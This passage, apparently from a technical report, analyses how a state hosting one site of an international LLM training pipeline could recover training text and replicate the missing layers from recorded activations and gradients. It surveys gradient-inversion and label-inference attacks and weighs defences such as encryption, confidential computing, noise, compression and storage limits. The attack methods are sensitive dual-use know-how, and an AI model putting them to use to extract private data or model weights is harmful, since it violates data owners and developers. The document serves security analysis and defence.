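A rebuild a tenth of the way through the run saves at most 11 days, which is hardly worth the diplomatic damage from a seizure. The assumption of equally useful records is also too optimistic at that point, because the model has seen only 1.56 trillion tokens and a trillion-token log would go back to when it was barely trained. Near the end, the state can choose among far more records, the weights change more slowly, and little training remains.

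Text processed near the end of training may also be more useful. Meta raised the share of very high-quality data in the final phase, and used about 800 billion tokens to extend the model's maximum text length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. A log that stopped before this extension would contain no examples of how the missing layers process very long documents.

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, causes new drift. Meta fine-tuned its largest model for around 9,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, about twelve times the lowest rate in its pretraining schedule. Even so, the older log might still be useful. *Represented but misread* (2026) took versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning and joined the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other, without converting the activations between them. It then tested whether the combined model could judge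 the authorship of textbook summaries.

A model called Apertus did at least as well as its base model when the first 8 of its 32 layers came from before fine-tuning and the rest from after it. It lost the tested ability when the first 8 layers came from the fine-tuned version and the other 24 from the base model. This suggests that the layers could still use each other's activations after fine-tuning, but that the early layers could change the model's behaviour. A state that held the last site, with its post-trained layers, but had only pretraining records for the earlier stages might therefore get a working model that behaved partly like the untuned version.

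The finished model may also differ from every model in the log. Meta averaged checkpoints from the last phase of pretraining to produce its final pretrained model. The K2 Team trained five specialised versions of its largest model by reinforcement learning, then merged their weights. A state could record the traffic from all five and still have no pairs from the merged model, unless the developers later ran that model through the same pipeline.

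If they ran the model to test it or to serve users, the weights would stay fixed and every recorded pair would describe the same function. This traffic would include no gradients, but drift would no longer limit how far back in the records the state could go. At 33 kilobytes per token, even a year of records could be worth keeping.

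## What gradient-inversion results say about this traffic

A log made during training contains gradients as well as activations. Since 2019, researchers working on gradient inversion have shown that gradients can reveal the data a model is training on, sometimes word for word. Most of this work deals with weight gradients, so it may not apply directly to a pipeline between countries, where activation gradients cross the boundary.

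Gradient inversion is usually studied in federated learning, where several clients, such as hospitals, hold copies of the same model, compute weight gradients on their own private records, and send these to a server that averages them. The attacker is usually the server. According to *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026), such attacks assume the attacker can intercept a client's gradients and knows the model's architecture and all its weights. A state that holds one stage of a pipeline does not know all the weights.

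### Searching for an input with the same gradient

The basic method comes from Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The attacker makes up a random input x′ and label y′, runs them through the model and computes the weight gradient they produce. It then adjusts both to make this error as small as possible:

‖∇L(x′, y′) − ∇L(x, y)‖²

Here ∇L(x, y) is the recorded weight gradient, which came from the private input x and its label y.

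For example, suppose a model multiplies its input x by a single weight of 2, the correct answer is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The weight gradient is then (2x − 1)x. If the attacker records a gradient of 15, it might try x = 1, which gives 1, then x = 4, which gives 28, then x = 3, which gives 15. An input of −2.5 would also give 15, but a real model has billions of weights, so a wrong input is much less likely to match all of their gradients.

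Text is harder to reconstruct because words can't be changed gradually. Zhu and colleagues instead adjusted the tokens' embedding vectors, then replaced each vector with the nearest real token. They tested this on a randomly initialized BERT, a model that fills in missing words. The guesses began as gibberish, but after 30 rounds one almost matched the original sentence, an invitation to submit papers to a conference.

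Gradient inversion was slower for batches than for single examples. The gradient does not depend on the order of the examples, so a batch of eight has 40,320 orderings that match it equally well, and the search was slow to converge on one. Zhu and colleagues addressed this by updating one example at a time, but larger batches still took more iterations.

### Testing which tokens were in the batch

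Later attacks on text make use of the structure of the weight gradient. A linear layer multiplies each token's input vector xᵢ by a weight matrix W to get an output yᵢ. Let δᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to yᵢ. The weight in row a and column b links input number a to output number b, so its gradient for this token is the a-th number of xᵢ times the b-th number of δᵢ. The table of all these products is called the outer product of xᵢ and δᵢ. The layer's weight gradient is the sum of one such table for each of the n tokens in the batch:

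∂L/∂W = x₁ᵀδ₁ + x₂ᵀδ₂ + … + xₙᵀδₙ

Suppose a batch has two tokens, "ferry" with the input vector (1, 0, 1) and "leaves" with (0, 1, 1). Their output gradients are (1, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 1). The outer products of each token's input vector and output gradient add up to a matrix with rows (1, 2, 1), (3, 1, 1) and (4, 3, 2).

Every column of this matrix is a mixture of the two input vectors, although neither vector appears in it. In both input vectors, the third number is the sum of the first two, so the same is true of every column: 1 + 3 = 4, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 1 = 2. The attacker can now check every word in the vocabulary against this rule. If the vector for "nine" is (1, 1, 0), it breaks the rule, so "nine" was almost certainly not in the batch. "Ferry" and "leaves" both pass. With only three numbers, other words might pass by chance, but with thousands of numbers this is very unlikely.

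If the batch had also contained "nine", mixtures of the columns could generally have produced any vector of three numbers, so every word would have passed. The test therefore works only if the batch has fewer tokens than there are numbers in each vector.

*DAGER* (2024) turns this test into an attack in two steps:

1. The attacker tests every token in the vocabulary against a weight gradient from the first attention layer, which gives a list of the tokens in the batch.
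2. It runs possible openings of a sequence through the first layer and tests the results against the gradient from the second. It keeps the openings that pass and extends them one token at a time.

ROUGE-1 measures how many words two texts share, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Text reconstructed from the gradients of Llama 2 7B, which is 4,096 numbers wide, scored 99.7 on batches of 128 short film reviews. GPT-2 is only 768 numbers wide, which limited how large a batch could be recovered. Its score fell from 98.0 with 32 reviews to 2.8 with 64.

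### More recent attacks

Many early tests relied on convenient assumptions. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2025) dropped some of them. Its attack, first presented in 2024, did not require the length of each sequence, and it worked with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training and so adds noise to the gradient. On BERT-type models, the attack recovered up to 92.9% of the text in standard tests. Under the more realistic conditions, it beat the best earlier attack by up to 48.5 percentage points. The tests used batches of up to 128 sequences, but only in fine-tuning.

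*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) attacks batches of longer texts. It first shortlists likely tokens, then builds candidate sentences from them, using a language model to favor fluent text. Finally, it computes the gradient each candidate would have produced and picks the small set of candidates whose gradients best add up to the recorded one.

Li and Li tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with film reviews of up to 512 tokens. On batches of 16 reviews, their attack scored 76.4 on ROUGE-L, which also takes word order into account. DAGER scored 31.6, partly because it often merged reviews that began alike. Li and Li still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews, the largest they tried.

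*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) handles imprecise gradients. Its method measures how far a vector is from passing the test for a token and adjusts the vector to reduce that distance, rather than only giving each token a pass or a fail. With Google's Gemma 3 4B and passages of 16 tokens, it scored about 99 on ROUGE-1 for batches of one, two and four passages, and 92.2 for eight. Rounding the gradients to bfloat16, a two-byte format common in AI training, lowered its score for four passages only from 99.1 to 94.5, while DAGER's fell to zero. The method is slow because it tries 500 random starting points for each token and adjusts each one 3,000 times.

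*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gets past the limit on the number of tokens by having the server tamper with the model before sending it to the clients, so that different parts of the gradient expose different tokens. A host state can't do this because it doesn't choose the weights at the other sites, and a state that wants to keep recording in secret has good reason not to disturb the training at all.

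### How these batches compare with pretraining

The next table compares the number of tokens per batch with the model's width. For the film reviews, the token count is the maximum possible.

| Batch | Width | Tokens | Tokens divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 short texts, GPT-2 (*DAGER*) | 768 | 391 | 0.5 |
| 8 passages, Gemma 3 4B (Kalikman and colleagues) | 2,560 | 128 | 0.05 |
| 128 film reviews, GPT-J (Li and Li) | 4,096 | 65,536 | 16 |
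| Pretraining batch, Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 16 million | About 1,000 |
| Pretraining batch, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 94.4 million | About 13,000 |

The basic test for tokens is useless when the batch has 1,000 times as many tokens as the model's width. Both *DAGER* and Kalikman and colleagues report that the signal fades as the number of tokens approaches the width. Li and Li had success with larger batches, but Meta's batch had at least 240 times as many tokens as their largest.

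Rounding makes the attack even harder. If the contributions of 16 million tokens point in unrelated directions, a typical one is about a four-thousandth the size of their sum. A bfloat16 number is accurate only to about one part in 256, so a single token's contribution would mostly disappear unless the sites exchanged more precise numbers.

This doesn't prove that large batches are safe. At 17 bits per token, the text in Meta's batch would fit into about 34 megabytes, while a weight gradient for 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so a better attack could exist. The gap also looks smaller when measured in sequences, since Meta's batch had about 2,000 and Li and Li tried 128. An attacker who already suspected that a certain document was in the batch would have an easier task, because they could compute that document's gradient and check whether it helped explain the recorded sum.

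Fine-tuning batches can be far smaller, which makes the attacks more realistic against fine-tuning. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains only small added matrices, which lowers the limit on tokens per batch again. Sami and colleagues point out that DAGER then fails once the batch has more tokens than the rank of those matrices, typically between 1 and 64.

### What carries over to a pipeline boundary

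Large batches offer no protection at a pipeline boundary, because the messages contain a separate vector for every token and these vectors are not summed before they cross. Much of the effort in the attacks above goes into separating texts that summing has mixed together, which a host state does not need to do.

Except for the server that tampers with the model, the attackers described above all test their guesses by running them through the model, or at least through its first few layers. A state at site B can't do this because it lacks the weights of site A's layers. It can't even list the vectors to test, because DAGER's list comes from the table of starting vectors, which is also at site A.

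A state at site B can compute weight gradients for its own stage, as the training software does anyway, but these add no information to the log. In the two-token example, site B would already have the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and the output gradient for each. The weight gradient is the sum of the products of each vector and its output gradient, so it contains less information than those records.

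Weight gradients might provide some information about the period before recording began, because a state that seized the machines would find the optimiser's running average of past weight gradients in their memory. With common settings, this average covers roughly the last ten steps, or about 160 million tokens for Meta's model, so recovering text from it would be even harder than from a single batch.

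*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack whose setup most closely matches a host state's position. In the paper's main example, a client fine-tunes a 32-layer Llama 2 model on private text. The client holds the first two and last two layers, and a server holds the 28 in between. Like site B, the server receives activations from the early layers and gradients from the late ones.

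The attack uses a trained decoder to turn activations into a first draft of the text, then searches for text that better reproduces both the recorded activations and the recorded gradients. Gradients help because the labels are the same text shifted by one word, so both records depend on the same text. Many attacks on weight gradients recover the right words but not their order. Activations avoid this problem because the position of every vector at a boundary is known to the server.

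But Qin and colleagues assume that the server has the public weights from which fine-tuning started, and that fine-tuning changes them little. The same assumption limited the activation inversion attack, and it fails for a secret model trained from scratch. Even with the right weights, adding gradients to activations may recover only a few more tokens, as Politis and Pappas found with GPT-2.

### Reading labels from returned gradients

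Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) showed in *iDLG* that an attacker can also read labels directly from weight gradients. This always works when each example has one correct answer and the model trains with cross-entropy loss. The gradient for each answer's score (its logit) is the answer's predicted probability, minus 1 if the answer is correct, so only the correct answer's gradient is negative. The last layer's weight gradient preserves this difference in sign, which reveals the label.

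In a pipeline, the gradient of the last layer's weights stays at the last site. *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning* (Liu and Lyu, 2022) infers labels using only the activation gradients that the later layers send back. Examples with the same label tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions, so the attack clusters the gradients and uses one labelled example per class to assign a label to each cluster. It does not need the weights of the later layers.

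The attacker got every label right on all six image data sets when only the final layer was missing. When the attacker held only the first layer, accuracy was 99.9% for handwritten digits, 74.5% for CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and 22.1% for CIFAR-100 (100 classes), where random guessing would have given about 1%.

In the three-site example, only a state at site B would need to recover the labels, since A and C already have the text. That state would have a harder task than Liu and Lyu did, because a language model may have 128,000 possible labels instead of 100. Attention also makes the clusters less distinct, because the gradient returned for "ferry" depends on the prediction for "leaves" and on the predictions at every later position. Nobody appears to have tried this clustering on such a language model.

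The gradients might still help a state that was trying to decipher activations as if they were a code. The activation for "ferry" and the gradient returned one position earlier, for "The", both depend on the word "ferry". If two activations fall into the same cluster, the gradients one position before them should tend to cluster together too. The state could use this to check its guesses, even without any labelled examples.

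Liu and Lyu recommend attacking early in training, when the model assigns all answers about equal probability and the gradient therefore depends mostly on the label. Later, gradients shrink as the predictions improve. A state that wants the missing layers has little reason to seize a site early, but one that mainly wants the text might have reason to.

### When several sites hold copies of the same stage

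Weight gradients cross between sites if a developer combines pipelines with data parallelism between distant sites. Suppose sites A1, B1 and C1 form one pipeline, and A2, B2 and C2 form another that trains on different text. Activations and their gradients travel along each pipeline. At the end of each step, sites that hold the same stage also exchange weight gradients, A1 with A2, B1 with B2 and C1 with C2. Chen and colleagues would avoid this by keeping all the copies of a stage in one data centre, but a project might spread them out so that losing one site doesn't stop the run.

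Site A1 is then in almost the same position as the attacker in federated learning. It has the table of starting vectors and the weights of the early layers, and it receives a weight gradient computed from text it has never seen. Averaging the two sites' gradients wouldn't hide A2's share, because A1 can subtract its own. Zhu and colleagues warned in 2019 that any participant in this kind of exchange could attack its neighbours.

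Batch size is the main obstacle. If the two pipelines split a batch of 16 million tokens equally, A2's gradient sums over 8 million tokens, nearly 500 times the width of Llama 3.1 405B. Summing before sending matters a great deal, because a single training sequence for that model had 8,192 tokens, only half its width, and the token test might work on a separate weight gradient for each sequence. Developers have no reason to send these gradients separately, since doing so would multiply the traffic.

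A state at B1 would gain less. It would receive a weight gradient from B2, but that stage's inputs are activations from A2, and the state would have no list of possible activations to test.

Sending weight changes after several steps, as in DiLoCo, doesn't by itself hide the text. *DAGER* tested a GPT-2 client that trained on 16 short reviews for ten epochs, in batches of four, before sharing its update, and still recovered the text with a ROUGE-1 score of 95.4. In a large run, the protection again comes from the amount of text behind each update, which grows with each step between exchanges.

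An ordinary pipeline may also send one weight gradient across a border, for the word table that the first and last stages share. Zhu and colleagues note that such a gradient can show which words were in a batch, but not their order. It can do so because words that didn't appear as inputs get no gradient from the input side. Here A and C exchange this gradient, and both already have the text. Someone who tapped the cable would also learn little, since most of the vocabulary probably appears somewhere in 16 million tokens.

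Weight gradients sent between sites may expose the missing layers more than the training text. Suppose a spy gave the state a copy of A's weights and optimiser averages from one training step, and the state also tapped the link between A1 and A2. It could then use the recorded gradients to update its copy at every step, as the two sites do, and the copy would stay current apart from rounding errors. If it had recorded the link since the first step and knew the random seed for the starting weights, it wouldn't need the spy. It would have to capture every step and know the optimiser's settings, which are probably the same at the site it holds, but it would get the actual layers without training replacements.

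## Whether the traffic can be made unreadable or useless

Encrypting the links between sites would stop a spy who taps the cable from reading the traffic, but it would give much less protection against a state that hosts one of the sites. Site B can't run ordinary layers on encrypted activations, so its machines decrypt each message on arrival, and anyone who controls those machines can copy the decrypted message.

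Encryption can still protect traffic sent before a seizure. Suppose a state records the encrypted traffic between the sites for six months, then seizes site B and finds the key on its machines. If the sites had used the same key throughout, the state could decrypt all six months of traffic. Protocols such as TLS 1.3 avoid this by creating fresh keys for each connection. The sites would also have to delete their old keys and reconnect often, since a pipeline might otherwise keep one connection open for weeks.

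### Machines that hide data from their owner

Confidential computing is meant to protect data while a machine is using it, even from the machine's owner. The main processor encrypts a program's memory with keys that stay inside the chip. The GPU accepts only encrypted data from outside and blocks the rest of the machine from reading its memory. Before site A sends anything, the chips at site B sign a statement identifying the software they are running. Site A checks the signature and sends its activations only if site B is running approved software, which would have no function for recording them.

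Confidential computing, which AMD's processors and NVIDIA's H100 already support, would protect both the layers and the text if it worked against the owner of the building. It would also hide the weights of the stage at the seized site, so the state could switch the machines off but learn nothing from them. Dong and colleagues recommend this approach because they found no good way to disguise activations. They also consider homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, but judge it far too slow.

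In 2025, academic researchers published several attacks, including TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that used physical access to defeat confidential computing protections on current server processors. A host state that seized the site would have physical access for as long as it held the building. Confidential computing might therefore do more to stop dishonest staff from recording in secret than to stop the state.

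### What a changed message can hide

A developer could also alter the activations so that they are less useful even after decryption. This is unlikely to protect the layers, because the next stage has to be able to use what it receives. If B alters its output before sending it, C's layers learn to use the altered version. A state at C holds those layers, so its replacement for the missing layers only has to produce the altered version. Random transforms at the boundaries have the same weakness when the host site takes part in them.

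The text may be easier to protect, because C's layers need enough information to predict the next word but may not need the exact words that came before it.

### Noise

Suppose B adds a random number to each entry of h₂ before sending it. If the noise averages zero and has variance σ², a replacement r trained on the noisy records has an average squared error of

‖r − h₂‖² + dσ²

where d is the number of entries. The noise term is the same for every replacement, so the best fit is still the one that reproduces h₂ without the noise. For example, if the correct value is 5 and the noisy records are 3, 6, 4 and 7, their average is still 5. Real activations rarely repeat exactly, but a replacement uses the same weights for every token, which has a similar averaging effect. The state might need more tokens, but the noise would not hide what the missing stage does.

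Gao and Zhang tested adding noise to the activations that a client sends in split learning. The table shows their results on Tiny ImageNet, where the server had 50 images per class. The last row gives the error in the images the server recovered, so a higher number means the inputs are better protected.

| Noise level (σ) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's accuracy | 80.3% | 79.8% | 79.9% | 80.1% |
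| Accuracy with the server's substitute | 74.5% | 77.8% | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| Error in recovered images | 0.036 | 0.086 | 0.211 | 0.369 |

The noise made the recovered images ten times less accurate and barely harmed the original model, but it also improved the substitute for the client's layers. Gao and Zhang suggest that noise slows the original model's training, which lets the substitute catch up. Layers that train on noisy activations may also learn to tolerate a substitute's mistakes. The substitute did not train on the recorded activations, so this test doesn't show how much adding noise would hinder layer-wise distillation.

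Another defense adds noise to the gradients that the client receives. At the strongest setting tested on CIFAR-10, the noise reduced the original model's accuracy from 93.2% to 73.2% and the substitute's from 86.5% to 68.3%. The original lost more accuracy than the substitute, so the gap between them narrowed from 6.7 to 4.9 points.

Hiding text takes a lot of noise. Suppose an attacker has computed the activations that "ferry" and "train" would produce, and wants to know which one is in a noisy record. Only noise along the line between the two vectors can cause a mistake. If the vectors are 10 standard deviations of that noise apart, the attacker picks the wrong one about once in 3.5 million tries. To hide the word, the noise must be nearly as large as the difference between the vectors, but the later layers may need that difference to make good predictions.

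Dong and colleagues ran into this problem with Llama 3 8B. They disguised activations from its middle layer in several ways, then tried to recover the text with a trained decoder:

- Rounding the model's weights to four bits barely affected either the model or the recovery of text.
- A little noise in the token vectors pushed the model's MMLU score below 40%, while the decoder worked almost as well as before. Five to ten times as much noise stopped the decoder, but the model was then close to guessing.
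- Setting 70% or more of the activation's numbers to zero also reduced the model to near guessing. The recovered text still scored above 70 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the original.

These results may make noise look like a worse defence during training than it is, because Dong and colleagues disguised the activations of a model that had already been trained. Gao and Zhang trained an image model with noise, and its performance hardly dropped. Neither group tested whether training a language model with noise from the start makes its text harder to recover.

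### A penalty for revealing the input

NoPeek is a defence designed for split learning. It trains the client's layers to produce activations that depend less on the input, using a measure called distance correlation. This is high when inputs that are far apart tend to give activations that are far apart, and zero when the two are independent. The model trains to reduce

α · DCOR(x, h₁) + (1 − α) · L

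where DCOR is the distance correlation between the input x and the activation h₁, L is the ordinary loss, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty did not protect the client's three layers when Erdoğan and colleagues tested it against a server that searches for the client's inputs and weights together. At the stronger of two penalty settings, the original model recognised 96.34% of handwritten digits and the clone 96.35%. For pictures of clothing, the figures were 82.3% and 82.7%. The recovered images were slightly less accurate than without the penalty, but still clear.

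Gao and Zhang's attack also survived NoPeek. On handwritten digits, the substitute was 1 percentage point less accurate than the original without the penalty, and 1.2 to 3.6 points less accurate with it. The results on CIFAR-10 show what the developer pays:

| Strength of penalty (α) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.2% | 87.6% | 78.6% | 68.0% | 62.6% |
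| Server's substitute | 82.8% | 75.3% | 64.4% | 60.1% | 55.1% |

The gap widened by about 4 points at best, and the original model lost almost 15 points to achieve that. This attack learns from the server's layers, which still reveal what kind of activation they require, no matter how weakly it depends on the input.

### Swapping the words before training

*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* describes GHOST, a method that replaces the tokens in a text before the model sees it. For each token, GHOST looks for substitutes with similar starting vectors but different meanings, excluding other forms of the same word, such as "go" for "went". It then chooses the combination of substitutes that keeps the activations in every layer as close as possible to those of the original text.

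*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* reports that the strongest attacks on its method, GHOST, recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens, while the fine-tuned models performed about as well as models trained on the real text. But these attacks used weight gradients, and activations may be harder to protect this way. A state that had A's weights and searched for the tokens behind each activation would find the substitute tokens, as the developer intended. But a decoder trained on ordinary text might return the original words, because GHOST is designed to keep the activations close to those the original words would have produced. Apparently no one has tested this.

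The method would not protect the layers, because the substitutes are real inputs to the missing stages and the recorded outputs are what those stages computed from them. GHOST also needs a trained model to choose the substitutes, so it suits fine-tuning better than the start of pretraining.

### Compressing activations

Some developers already change the messages to make them smaller. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) reduced activations and activation gradients to a hundredth of their size. Avraham and colleagues used this method to train Pluralis's 8.6-billion-parameter model.

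The method restricts what the layers can add to an activation. A layer normally adds a vector that can point in any direction, but here all the additions must lie within a small set of directions shared by every stage. In the main experiments, there were 40 of these directions for activations with 4,096 numbers. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the shared directions, and let t be a fixed vector that depends only on the token and its position. The sender transmits

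z = (h − t)U

and the receiver recovers the activation exactly:

h = zUᵀ + t

For example, suppose activations have three numbers, the only shared direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the fixed vector for "ferry" is (1, 0, 2). If h is (4, 4, 2), then h − t is (3, 4, 0), and the sender sends only the number 5. The receiver multiplies the shared direction by 5 to get (3, 4, 0), then adds the fixed vector to get (4, 4, 2).

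A host site has to hold U to do its part of the training, so the compression hides nothing from it. The replacement's task may get simpler, since it has to produce only 40 numbers per token. Each token also supplies fewer equations, so at the same compression, a stage with 135 billion weights would need at least 824 million tokens, instead of 8 million, to provide as many equations as unknowns. But Meta's 405-billion-parameter run processed 824 million tokens in about five minutes.

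Much of what compression removes is redundant. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky, 2026) examined a small language model trained without any such restriction. After the token vectors were subtracted, about 250 of the 1,024 directions accounted for at least 99% of the activations' total squared size.

Compression also makes the log much easier to store. The traffic in one direction over Meta's whole run would shrink from 510 petabytes to about 5, which is 2% of the capacity of Meta's storage system.

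This kind of compression may also expose the text. The receiver must know that a token is "ferry" to add the fixed vector for "ferry", so every stage needs the text. Janson and colleagues use a similar method and send the token numbers with each compressed activation. In the three-site example, site B would then have matched pairs for A's stage and the labels for training a replacement for C's. The compression would therefore remove most of the protection that comes from a middle site's poor records.

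Compression can also work without the receiver having the tokens. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Brady and colleagues, 2026) puts a small trained network on each side of a boundary, one to shrink the activation and one to expand it. At 128 times compression, a 4,096-number activation becomes 32 numbers, or 512 bits at two bytes each. That is far more than the 17 bits needed to identify a token, although some of the space has to describe the context.

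Aboudib and colleagues also found that heavy compression degrades models more than earlier tests suggested. In models with 2 and 3.5 billion parameters and at least eight stages, their method raised the loss by 0.24 to 0.30, or perplexity by 27% to 35%. The 2025 method raised the loss by 0.40 to 0.45, and that increase was still growing. Volunteers with home internet connections may have to accept this, but governments with a dedicated link could avoid it by sending full activations.

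### Sending a random part of each activation

In *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*, Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2026) leave out 90% or 95% of the numbers in each activation. A shared formula determines which numbers are sent, and the selection changes from token to token. Both sites can run the formula, so they don't need to transmit the positions of those numbers.

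A host state can run it too. It would train its replacement by comparing only the numbers that crossed the boundary. If each number has the same chance q of being sent, the average error over those numbers is

q‖r − h‖²

which is smallest for the same replacement as the full error. At 95% masking, 20 tokens supply as many numbers as one complete activation. For a state with limited storage, this may be an advantage, because the same disks would hold examples from 20 times as many tokens.

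Masking alone damaged the model badly, so one copy of the pipeline occasionally processed text without masking, and its gradients corrected the others. The table shows scores for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems (HumanEval), school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical questions (MedQA).

| Training method | HumanEval | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 17.7% | 37.8% | 28.0% |
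| 95% masked | 7.2% | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| 95% masked, with unmasked corrections | 20.7% | 34.1% | 32.1% |

At 99% masking, the model's performance did not recover even with the corrections. Ramasinghe and colleagues tested the method only for further training of existing models and do not claim that it works for pretraining.

At the width of Llama 3 405B, 5% of an activation is 819 numbers, or about 13,100 bits, which could easily hold the token's identity. They did not test whether an attacker could recover it. The site with the unmasked copy would also receive some complete activations.

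### Where to put the stages

The developer can also limit what each country receives. One site could hold both the first and last stages, so that no other site would need the text or the labels. But, as in a V-shaped schedule, the state hosting that site would have matched pairs for the rest of the model.

The developer could make that site's share of the model small. Pluralis' *Training Architecture* gives an example of a 50-layer model with four layers in the first stage, two in the last and the rest split among eleven middle stages. A state that seized the last stage would have matched pairs for the other 48 layers only as a single block. By the earlier formula, training a replacement for 96% of Llama 3.1 405B on a trillion tokens would take about 6.2% of the original compute, compared with 4.3% for two-thirds of the model. The block's depth would be a bigger obstacle than the added compute.

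If one country holds several stages, they should be adjacent. Suppose five sites, A to E, hold consecutive stages. A country with B and C receives A's output and sends D's input, so it has only one end of each block of stages it lacks. A country with B and D sends C's input and receives C's output, which gives it matched input-output pairs for training a replacement for C.

Engineers who care only about speed may overlook this. To give their compression a hard test, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model across four regions in North America, Europe and Asia, with one layer per stage and no two consecutive stages in the same region. If they had assigned stages to the regions in rotation, each region would have had matched pairs for nearly every run of three layers it lacked, and such short runs are the easiest to replace.

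Spreading copies of each stage over several countries would reduce the share of traffic that each site receives. In Pluralis' current system, each machine sends its output to the least busy copy of the next stage. With four equally fast copies, a site would receive about a quarter of the tokens, which is still 3.9 trillion for a run as long as Meta's. The copies would also have to exchange weight gradients or weights between countries, which could expose the layers more directly.

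### How long a site can keep records

Once a site has finished the backward pass for a micro-batch, it no longer needs the activations. The partner countries could limit the storage in each building and send inspectors to check it. A middle site would need space for copies of its own weights and the optimiser's averages, but not for a training set.

For Llama 3.1 405B, 100 terabytes would hold full activations for about 3 billion tokens, or 19 minutes of Meta's training run. With activations compressed a hundredfold, the same space would hold 31 hours of the run. A developer who compresses the traffic would therefore need a much stricter storage limit to get the same protection.

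Inspectors would also have to look for unexplained processors and outgoing traffic, because a state could train its replacement stages during the run without storing anything, or copy the activations to another building. After an open seizure, the state could bring in as many disks as it liked, but the storage limit would still have kept it from building up months of records beforehand.
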